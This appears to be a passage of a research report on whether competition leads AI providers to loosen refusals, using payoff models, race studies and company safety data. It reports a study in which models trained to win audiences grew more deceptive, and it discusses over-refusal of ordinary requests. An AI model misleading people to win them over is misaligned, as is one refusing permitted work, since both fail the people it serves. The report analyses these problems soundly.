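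In March Luka partly reversed the change. Anyone who had signed up before 1 February could go back to the earlier version, but new customers could not, the Reuters journalist Anna Tong reported. Luka seems to have wanted to calm its existing customers while keeping the stricter rules for everyone else. If it had mainly wanted to attract people with fewer restrictions, it would have offered the old version to new customers too. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, had said the company couldn't yet make an unfiltered product "really safe for everyone", according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*.

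### One blocked task, or no limits

Most people rarely encounter refusals, so even a strong dislike of them may have little influence on which assistant the average person chooses. Fewer than 3% of the responses in Pasch's data were ethical refusals. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary study of votes on LMArena, found that people's view of a model's quality was closely related to its benchmark scores, its reasoning ability and how much text it could process at once. Their tastes differed mainly over style, such as tone, length and formatting.

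Capability and price also matter in the consumer market. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25%, and Grok, which is advertised as freer, for under 2%. Claude had 7% overall but a third of coding tasks, which suggests that many people choose it for its coding ability.

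The survey also included an experiment in which people chose between imaginary subscription plans. Price was the main reason for 38% of their choices. They would pay about $11 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, more than for any other feature tested. That fits the anger at AI Dungeon's moderators. Zou did not include refusals among the features, so the experiment can't show what people would pay to avoid them.

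Someone whose usual assistant refuses a task can take that task to another assistant and then return to the first. About 43% of the people in Zou's survey deliberately used different assistants for different kinds of task. Companies' apps often use several models at once, as Benzell and Fradkin discuss in *One LLM to rule them all?*, so many companies can also send a blocked task to another model. Hugging Face did something similar when it turned to GLM-5.2 during an attack. Likewise, a programmer who complains about Claude Fable 5's refusals may keep paying for it and use another model for the blocked work, in which case the provider loses only some requests.

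People who want no limits at all are harder to keep. Someone who writes explicit fiction every day will keep running into the same rule, and a more accurate classifier won't help, because the provider means to block that content. A provider has to change its policy to win these users, whereas it could win back many of the users it lost to mistaken refusals just by making fewer of them.

The sources contain no good estimate of how many people want a model with no limits. OpenRouter's figures suggest that role-play users generate a lot of traffic, but only some of them want content that a mainstream provider would refuse. They often reach a model through an app whose owner chooses the supplier for all its users. When Latitude changed its main supplier, it also moved players who had never complained about a refusal.

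## When does competition push all providers to refuse less?

Losing customers over refusals gives a provider a reason to loosen its limits only if loosening costs less than those customers are worth. A simple model of two firms makes the comparison exact. The firms share revenue of 100 equally, and each chooses a strict or a lax refusal threshold. If only one firm is lax, it wins revenue of s from the other. Each lax firm also bears an expected cost of L, which covers fines, scandal and the buyers who leave after an incident. What a firm earns depends on both choices:

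| | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is strict** | 50 | 50 − s |
| **Firm is lax** | 50 + s − L | 50 − L |

Going lax changes the firm's earnings by s − L whether its rival is strict or lax. Against a lax rival, the firm pays L but wins back the s it was losing. Going lax is therefore the better choice exactly when s exceeds L, whatever the rival does.

Suppose s is 8 and L is 3. A firm that goes lax alone earns 55 and leaves its rival with 42. The rival can earn more by going lax too, but then both firms earn 47, which is 3 less than when both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player makes the choice that pays it best and both end up worse off.

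If L is 10, a firm that goes lax alone earns 48, less than the 50 it had before. Its rival's earnings drop to 42, and would drop to 40 if it went lax too. Both firms therefore stay strict. But the lax firm would still earn more than its rival, so a firm that cared mainly about market share might loosen its limits anyway.

Firms can also reduce s. Suppose a strict firm offers trusted access to vetted customers and wins back three quarters of the revenue it would otherwise lose. That cuts s from 8 to 2, and an L of 3 is then enough to keep both firms strict. A lone lax firm would earn 49, and two lax firms would earn 47 each. In this example, the vetting programme is worth running only if it costs less than 1, the gap between L and the new s. The programme also has to keep attackers out, because a vetted user who causes an incident brings back some of the cost that strictness was meant to avoid.

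Real firms can relax their refusals gradually, starting with requests that many customers make and that rarely do harm, where s is large and L is small. Later steps will tend to please fewer people and carry more risk. Competition should then lower refusals only until the next step would lose firms as much as it gains them, and they will reach that point much sooner on requests about nerve agents than on requests for swearing.

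### Harm to outsiders

L includes only what the lax firm pays. If a criminal uses a lax model to write ransomware and attacks a hospital, the provider bears none of the hospital's losses unless a court or regulator makes it pay. Suppose each lax firm in the first example also causes 20 in harm to outsiders. When both go lax, the firms lose 6 between them and outsiders lose 40, but going lax is still each firm's best choice. A liability rule that made each lax firm pay just 6 of the 20 would raise L to 9, and both would stay strict.

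A low L also weakens the firms' interest in stopping the race. If L were zero, two lax firms would earn 50 each, the same as two strict ones, and would have no financial reason to agree on limits. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, although they also gain from being quick to market. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They also describe Microsoft's call for facial recognition regulation that would require companies to invest in reducing the risks, since a company may not recover what it spends on preventing misuse if nobody can hold it liable.

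Rules that cover only some companies can backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both can pay to make the system safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with safety. Suppose each receives 1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays half the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, so the product has 2 units of safety and each company earns 1.5.

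A regulator then requires the specialist to deliver at least 1.8 units. The developer can add nothing and earn 1.8, because the specialist has to reach the minimum anyway. The product is less safe than without the rule, and the specialist's earnings fall to 0.18. If the regulator instead required 2 units from the developer and 4 in the final product, safety would double and each company would earn 2. Each would gain from the other's extra spending, which it couldn't rely on without the rule.

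Something similar could happen with refusals if a mild rule required app makers to block misuse and the model's provider relaxed its own safeguards in response. But Laufer and colleagues assume that safety brings in revenue, whereas in the two-firm model strictness drives some customers away. Safeguards would therefore depend more on a rule that binds every firm.

### Buyers who prefer strict providers

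Some customers would leave a provider that became lax. If a provider gains 8 from its rival by going lax but loses 6 to the rival as schools and banks that fear embarrassment leave, the net s is 2, and an L of 3 keeps both firms strict.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows why business customers might pay for safety. It models one AI provider and several competing companies that use its system, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. An agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice bears the cost, and it can pay for extra training to make such accidents rarer. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others.

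However, the provider may invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits every company that uses the model, but it recovers only part of that value when it bargains over fees. The companies would collectively pay for more safety work, but each negotiates separately. Tsoy doesn't find the backfiring effect that Laufer and colleagues describe, and attributes the difference to the fact that they treat costs more simply and leave out competition and bargaining.

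Tsoy counts refusing to assist with misconduct as a form of safety, but the model leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that more safety training never makes the system less useful, which rules out over-refusal. The result is a reason to expect providers to spend on more accurate safeguards, but it provides little evidence about whether they will set stricter thresholds. A bank may pay for a chatbot that never insults its customers and still object when it refuses to explain how a fraud works.

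### A market that splits

Competition need not push every firm the same way, because some firms have more to fear from a safety failure than others. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that established companies have more to fear than newcomers, which attract less attention from the public and regulators. In its model, companies divide their training data between performance and safety, and each must keep its safety violations below the level that would damage its reputation. A newcomer that can get away with more violations puts more of its data into performance. It can then outperform an established company that has unlimited data, even though its own data is limited. The newcomer needs more data to do this if both companies face similar limits on violations, or if safety and performance conflict less.

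In the two-firm model, suppose L is 3 for the newcomer and 10 for the established firm, and s is 8. The newcomer goes lax, but the established firm stays strict because it earns 42 that way and would earn 40 if it also went lax.

The split may not last, because a lax rival can lower the established firm's L. Regulators and journalists have less reason to single out a company for answers that people can easily get elsewhere. If the established firm's L falls from 10 to 3 once the newcomer refuses less, the established firm earns 47 by also refusing less and only 42 by staying strict.

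Two established firms in this position could both stay strict for years, because neither gains by loosening first, and then both loosen quickly once one does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and in practice it is often hard to tell from a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match catalogued AI risks to simple games. The model classified 604 of the 1,612 risks as involving strategic choices, and matched each of those to three different games on average.

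A market with many firms can split into lax and strict ones even if they all have the same L. In the two-firm model, an s of 8 means that buyers worth 8 at each firm, or 16 in all, prefer a lax provider. Suppose ten firms share the market and L is still 3 for each. Once five have gone lax, each earns 3.2 from these buyers, slightly more than L. A sixth would bring that down to 2.7, less than L, so it stays strict. If L instead shrank in proportion to each firm's revenue, to 0.6, all ten would go lax.

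Researchers have studied similar splits among social media platforms. According to *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021), a platform funded by advertising has a reason to moderate only if its users get little enough out of posting compared with what they can get out of reading. Sasaki and Langbort (2024), in *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms*, find conditions under which a popular platform can enforce strict rules without losing users to a laxer one. These conditions depend partly on how news spreads and how closely knit the platform's communities are.

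*Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) gives an example in which a large platform loses almost all its users after banning a small group. The platform bans the group because keeping it would drive others away, and a newcomer with no rules takes the group in. Some of the remaining users like the group's posts and move to the newcomer, and then others follow those users. With a different mix of users, the large platform can choose from a wide range of rules without losing anyone.

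This chain reaction happens because people want to be where other users are. Chatbot users rarely meet each other, so a novelist who leaves Claude gives a programmer no reason to leave. A strict AI provider is therefore less likely to collapse suddenly. But it also lacks one of the platforms' commercial reasons for being strict, because trolls can drive other people off an unmoderated platform, while chatbot users don't see each other's requests.

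### A lead in capability

Customers may accept refusals if the strict firm's model is better at everything else, as many voters in Kireyev and Vitorino's study apparently did. If that advantage cuts s from 8 to 2, an L of 3 is enough to keep both firms strict.

This protection weakens as rivals catch up, and it can vary by field, since a firm that leads in coding may have no advantage in writing fiction. Pressure to refuse less should therefore be strongest where competing models are about equally good. A firm that is behind may also find removing refusals much cheaper than building a better model, especially if it has little reputation to lose.

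### Repeated play

Firms can change their thresholds at any time, so each can respond to what the other has done. In the first example, s is 8 and L is 3. Suppose each firm stays strict until the other goes lax, and then goes lax permanently. A firm that goes lax first earns 5 more in that period and 3 less in every later one. Let d be the value the firm places now on one unit of earnings next period. The later losses are worth 3d/(1 − d) today, which is more than 5 if d is above 5/8. In general, both firms can stay strict if d is above (s − L)/s.

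A sufficiently patient firm will therefore stay strict, even though it would gain by going lax in any single period. But this works only if its rival notices when it goes lax. If that takes two periods, the firm gains 5 twice before it starts to lose, and d must be above about 0.79 for it to stay strict. Looser refusals are hard to detect, because a provider can quietly loosen a classifier and outsiders can't easily tell a looser rule from a more accurate one. If L is zero, no amount of patience is enough, since the firms lose nothing when both are lax.

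Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely:

- The companies trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- A company gains little by breaking ranks.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Trusted access helps with the third and fourth conditions because it lowers s, which reduces both a strict firm's potential losses and a lax firm's potential gains. Sellers of uncensored models are unlikely to join any such understanding, since their selling point is that their models refuse less. But they may make it easier for the large firms to keep to one by taking some of the customers those firms would otherwise compete for.

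### Races to build AI first

The best-known theories of a race to the bottom in AI are about the speed of development. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level.

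If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, μ is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, and e is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (indifference) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Halving e when there are two teams raises the safety level to 1, which removes the risk.

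More information can make the race more dangerous. If the same two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The leader then bases its safety level on the size of its lead, and takes fewer precautions when the other team is close behind. This part of the model applies fairly well to refusals, since a provider with a large lead can also be stricter without falling behind.

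Other parts of the research on AI races don't apply directly to competition over refusals. Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety work slows a team down, but a classifier that blocks requests for malware needn't delay the next model. They also assume that the winner takes everything, whereas a provider that loses some customers keeps the rest and can change the classifier later. Their third assumption is that a disaster is equally bad for all the teams, but much of the harm from misuse falls on outsiders. Askell and colleagues base their argument about competition mainly on the advantage of being first, although their points about liability and cooperation apply more widely.

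*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Both figures are illustrative and depend on assumed inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan leaves sales to customers out of the prize, so refusals don't affect the race in the model.

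Publishing a model's weights pushes providers to refuse less, because it lets other people offer customers a version without refusals. One of Gan's results would therefore be misleading if applied to refusals. Gan found that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan's model predicts that the accord won't slow the race, but its effect on refusals might be different. If the audits covered safeguards against misuse, they could make it easier to notice a firm that had quietly loosened its limits.

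### Experiments

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants played companies racing to develop a technology. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

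A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. If both players always chose unsafe, each could expect about 61 points over an average game in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group, compared with 59 if both always chose safe. Participants still often chose unsafe development in all three groups.

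The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The main findings come from analyses that the researchers ran after these predictions failed, so they need confirmation. The clearest finding is that players tended to copy each other. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one.

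The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

If executives react to rivals as these players did, a provider might refuse less after a competitor does, without working out whether doing so is profitable. The experiment can't show that providers would do this, because the players were choosing how fast to develop, had no customers to lose, and bore all the risk themselves.

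AI models are poor substitutes for human players in this game. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) ran it with seven models in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that a model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate the expected payoff. Presenting the same game differently could also change a model's choices.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition for an audience, which is closer to the market for chatbots. They trained two small open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Although they told the models to stay truthful, in nine cases out of ten training increased the harmful behaviour they measured, such as misleading sales pitches or made-up news.

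These effects varied widely in size. With one training method, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, and its posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time. With the same method, the share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56% of 925 comparisons.

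El and Zou measured deception and other harmful content, not refusals. Their trained models misled an audience, whereas a permissive model gives users what they ask for. But the same kind of training could also reduce refusals. Ethical refusals rarely won the Chatbot Arena votes that Pasch analysed, so a developer that trained a model on such votes without separately rewarding justified refusals would probably make it more permissive, even if nobody had decided to.

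## Have the big providers relaxed their limits on speech and sexual content?

Several large providers have relaxed their rules on political and other controversial speech since early 2025, and refusals fell in the best comparison over time. On sexual content, however, OpenAI promised erotica for adults and then shelved the plan, and it has since made ChatGPT stricter for teenagers. Competition may have contributed to the change on speech, but other explanations fit the timing about as well.

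### New rules on controversial speech

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave and when they should refuse. OpenAI released the first version in May 2024 and a major revision in February 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents the revision as a commitment to intellectual freedom, under which no idea is "inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. A model should still never give detailed instructions for building a bomb, but it should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully and without promoting an agenda.

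OpenAI also tested how well its models followed the Model Spec, using a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The models did significantly better than the company's best system from May 2024. OpenAI thought policy changes might explain some of the improvement, but credited most of it to better alignment, meaning training that gets a model to behave as intended. Because the test covered the whole document, including its rules on accuracy, tone and formatting, it can't show how much of any fall in refusals came from the new policy.

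OpenAI relaxed its rules on images in March 2025, when it built a new image generator into ChatGPT. Joanne Jang, who then led the company's work on model behaviour, wrote that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. ChatGPT was now allowed to make pictures of public figures, who could opt out, and to show hateful symbols such as swastikas in educational or neutral contexts. These were changes of policy, since the old system could already recognise a request for a picture of a politician.

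Meta announced Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, in April 2025. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) quotes a company statement that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2%. According to interest.co.nz, Meta also reported that unequal refusals, where a model will argue one side of a dispute but not the other, were below 1%, and that Llama 4's answers showed a strong political lean about as often as Grok's and half as often as Llama 3.3's. The Grok comparison covers only political lean, though people often cite it alongside the refusal figures. All of these numbers come from Meta's own tests.

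Anthropic used to ban all lobbying and campaign content. In August 2025 it announced a narrower rule that allows political writing, policy research and civic education but still forbids deception and the targeting of voters. It said users had found that the blanket ban hindered legitimate work. Six months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. That means the model was better at recognising harmless requests, which doesn't require a rule change.

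Google has been slower to relax its limits. In 2024 it restricted what its Gemini chatbot would say about elections, and in March 2025 TechCrunch found that Gemini still declined to answer some basic political questions.

### Independent tests of political refusals

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has made the most direct comparison over time. In February 2024 it assessed six leading systems and concluded that broad, vague rules often unduly restricted lawful speech. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) then ran a similar assessment for the think tank, covering eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4. They gave each model 64 lawful but controversial prompts on subjects such as elections, human rights and misinformation. The models refused less often than those assessed in 2024. Those from xAI, Meta and the French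 company Mistral AI responded most openly, and Alibaba's was the most restrictive.

With 64 prompts per model, a single refusal changes a model's rate by about 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between companies mean little. The prompts were all lawful, which suits the think tank's purpose, but the test can't show whether the models also became more willing to give harmful help. The researchers reached the models through developer APIs, which may lack some of the filters in a consumer app.

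TechCrunch reported, however, that OpenAI's models had become more likely over time to refuse political prompts on SpeechMap, a public test that a pseudonymous developer launched in April 2025. The GPT-4.1 models, released that month, were slightly more permissive than their immediate predecessors but less so than one of the company's 2024 models. SpeechMap uses other AI models to sort responses into full answers, evasive answers and outright refusals, which introduces some errors.

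The two results may be compatible. SpeechMap's early results ended with GPT-4.1, while Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested GPT-5, released about four months later. Refusals can also fall across the industry while rising at one company. But SpeechMap's early results give reason to doubt that OpenAI's models became more open as soon as the Model Spec did.

In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study of ten models from six providers. Researchers asked the models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of these requests when the target was in a country that permits such criticism and 34% when it was in a country that restricts it. The researchers sent every request from Australia, so the laws where the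 user was don't explain the difference.

Gemini 3 Pro, for example, refused to write a protest flyer against the King of Thailand, citing the country's law against insulting the monarchy. Some models responded that they had a general policy against criticising named leaders when the subject was Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, but then wrote the flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Oversight Board points out that a model's explanation of its own refusal is poor evidence of the cause. The difference could come from training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions, and the study could not establish which.

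When the researchers asked only for an opinion about a government, refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries, but a gap appeared when they asked for material to distribute. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues similarly found that every model except DeepSeek's was more likely to write an abstract argument than a social media post. A test made up of essay questions will therefore make a model look more permissive than one made up of requests for posts and flyers.

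The Oversight Board's study used only seven questions and tested the models once, so it can't show change over time. But it shows that refusals remained common on some political subjects a year after the companies had promised more openness. Refusals such as those to insult the King of Thailand may have lasted because few American users, and even fewer American politicians, complain about them.

### Adult mode

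In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health problems, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who did not have them. Under the new policy, OpenAI would "treat adult users like adults".

OpenAI postponed the feature, which became known as adult mode, to early 2026, then postponed it again and in March shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on reporting by the *Financial Times*, reports that engineers had trouble getting models to produce sexual content reliably because the models had been trained to avoid it. When trained on data that included such content, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality,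 which the engineers found hard to filter out.

OpenAI's advisers feared that users would form unhealthy emotional attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees couldn't see how the feature served the company's mission. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it listed the lawsuits among the main risks to its business in a document for investors.

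Checking ages was also difficult. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with AI instead of asking for identity documents, and the error rate in its internal tests was about 10%. That figure combines children mistaken for adults, who would have been able to get erotica, with adults mistaken for children, who would have been denied it. If the rate was the same for children alone, about one in ten would have had access.

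Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests that their objection may have been decisive. In the two-firm model's terms, these investors evidently thought s, the revenue to be won from rivals, was too small to justify the risk. Less closely watched companies were already selling sexual chat, and xAI allowed sexual content in Grok, but OpenAI decided not to follow. The engineering problems might have stopped the project even if the investors had supported it.

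*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported in September that ChatGPT's adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict requests for erotica.

The model itself became somewhat worse at following this restriction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is a safety report on the models that ChatGPT began using in August. On difficult prompts based on real conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the rules on sexual content 91.4% of the time, compared with 97.0% for the model it replaced. OpenAI added a filter outside the model to stop graphic erotica from reaching users. OpenAI hadn't changed its policy, but someone testing the model without the filter could easily have concluded that the company was relaxing it.

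### Stricter limits for teenagers

OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec in December 2025 (Curry, 2025, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*). It also introduced parental controls and a system for predicting users' ages, according to OpenAI's *Teen safety policies gpt-oss-safeguard*. For the August 2026 update, the company trained GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid romantic role-play with teenagers and not to present itself as a replacement for human relationships. The same update removed the limits on text chats for free users (Help Net Security, 2026, *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users*), so teenagers with free accounts could also chat for longer.

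A teen version of ChatGPT followed on 18 August. It is the default for anyone the company identifies as 13 to 17, and it has tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content. It also must not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that OpenAI has in effect admitted that it can switch off harmful features at will and chooses to leave them on for adults. OpenAI does choose the settings for adults, but its own tests suggest that it can't simply switch these behaviours off, even for teenagers.

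The August safety report included test scores for answers to under-18s for the first time. Each figure below is the percentage of answers that followed OpenAI's rules. The prompts were chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
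|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, all users | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 91.4 | 97.4 |
| Sexual content, under 18 | 88.8 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 97.1 | 98.4 |
| Eating disorders, under 18 | 63.7 | 65.7 | 63.5 | 80.8 | 81.0 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, under 18 | 70.5 | 75.6 | 72.5 | 86.5 | 85.7 |
| Emotional reliance, under 18 | 92.7 | 94.4 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |

In October OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.6 Luna, the model for free users, with GPT-6 Luna. *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, cited the new safety report as showing that the score for emotional reliance among under-18s had dropped from 92.7% to 73.4%. The test roughly measures whether the model avoids encouraging teenagers to depend on it emotionally. The earlier score matches OpenAI's August report. If the two tests are comparable, GPT-6 Luna broke the rule against this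 encouragement in about 27% of the difficult cases tested, up from about 7%.

OpenAI probably didn't intend this. Its written rules for teenagers were getting stricter at the time, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that Astra, a more capable model from the same family, applied age-appropriate limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. A decision to allow more emotional reliance would presumably have shown up in both models.

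A side effect of training is more likely. 华尔街见闻 reported that GPT-6 refused less and wrote much longer answers, and that its scores on self-harm, gore and sexual content had also fallen. A model trained to be more forthcoming may also become too warm with a lonely teenager. But the new models resisted jailbreaks spread over several messages better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so their safeguards hadn't weakened across the board. Even if the drop in Luna's score was an accident, OpenAI chose to release the model.

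The true size of the drop is uncertain. The October report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists its under-18 tests under "safe completions", while the August report listed them under "disallowed content", so the company may have changed how it grades answers. The prompt sets may also be small, which could explain why OpenAI found no statistically significant differences in August between the new models and their predecessors on the under-18 tests, even though the score for eating disorders had risen by 17 points.

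A day after ChatGPT for Teens launched, Tangermann (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure*, judged from early impressions that it was unlikely to improve matters much. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested it extensively, found failures in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. The group published its verdict on 8 October, the day GPT-6 Luna began to reach free users, so it presumably did most of its testing on earlier models.

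OpenAI then tightened the rules again. In November, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that teenagers will no longer get practical details about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent, and that ChatGPT can end conversations fixated on violence. This lower threshold for refusal will block some harmless questions, perhaps from a teenager who hunts or is writing a story. Adults whom the age-prediction system mistakes for teenagers will face the same limits.

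### Why did the rules on speech change?

Better models explain part of the fall in refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. If the company had only loosened its rules, harmful answers should have become more common as refusals fell. But better models can't explain why Anthropic lifted its blanket ban on campaign content or why OpenAI allowed pictures of public figures. Those requests were easy to recognise, and the companies changed their minds about whether to allow them.

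The timing of the first changes is consistent with political pressure. OpenAI revised the Model Spec about three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, and Meta released Llama 4 in April. Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Axios that Meta's announcement was a "pretty blatant ideological play" to win over the administration. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke* also connected the announcement with Mark Zuckerberg's efforts to win the government's favour. Meta said it was addressing bias, writing that leading models had historically "leaned left" on debated topics, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right*.

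President Trump's order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing came in July 2025, too late to have caused either change, though the companies may have expected something like it. OpenAI's Model Spec lists keeping the company's "license to operate" among its goals, which could mean staying politically acceptable as well as avoiding lawsuits. However, Mistral's model was among the most open in the 2025 comparison, and a French company has much less reason to please the US government. American politics also doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted to offer erotica.

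Companies tend to cite users' complaints when they explain these changes, as Anthropic did for its new rule on political content and Altman did for adult mode. A company may respond to complaints simply because it wants a useful product. But it has more reason to listen if dissatisfied users can easily leave, so these statements don't show whether a company was responding to the complaints themselves or to competition.

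The most direct sign of competition is that Meta compared Llama 4's political lean with that of xAI's Grok when it announced the model. Axios noted that both companies were promoting their models as willing to answer questions that others refuse. Companies don't usually advertise something unless they think customers want it. But this doesn't show that Meta had lost any customers over refusals, and political lean mattered to the administration as well as to users.

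Adult mode fits the argument that competition leads established firms to loosen limits only where the likely gain exceeds the risk. It counts against the simpler argument that a large provider has to match whatever its rivals allow. Refusing political questions annoys many users, and answering them seldom leads to a lawsuit, while erotica could expose a company to claims involving children.

To separate these explanations, a researcher could give an older and a newer model the same prompts, including some that are clearly harmful, and sort the prompts by whether the company's written rules on them had changed. If refusals of harmless prompts fell just as much where the rules had stayed the same, and the newer model still refused the harmful ones, the likely cause would be that it is better at telling the two apart. Anyone can run this test on Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, whose weights are public.

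Political pressure should have the most effect on subjects that divide American parties and much less on equally sensitive subjects in other countries, such as the Thai monarchy. The Oversight Board's results are consistent with this, but they come from a single date, so they can't show which subjects changed. A change of government in Washington would be another test, since companies that loosened their rules to please one administration might tighten them for the next.

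Testing whether competition led providers to relax their limits would require the companies' own data. A provider could give randomly chosen groups of users slightly different refusal thresholds and compare how many in each group cancelled. If it loosened its rules after finding that stricter groups cancelled more often, competition would be a good explanation. If it loosened them even though cancellations barely differed, it must have had another reason. OpenAI already runs online experiments on its models' behaviour and used them to check the August update for harmful responses about self-harm, so it could probably run this one too.

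## What has xAI gained and lost by selling Grok as less restricted?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has done more than any other large developer to make permissiveness part of its brand. Its chatbot Grok gained American users quickly in 2025, and kept gaining them in January 2026 while it was producing sexualised images of real people by the million. Grok's place inside X, the social network Musk also controls, probably explains more of this growth than its looser rules do. The most serious penalties are still pending.

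### What xAI promised

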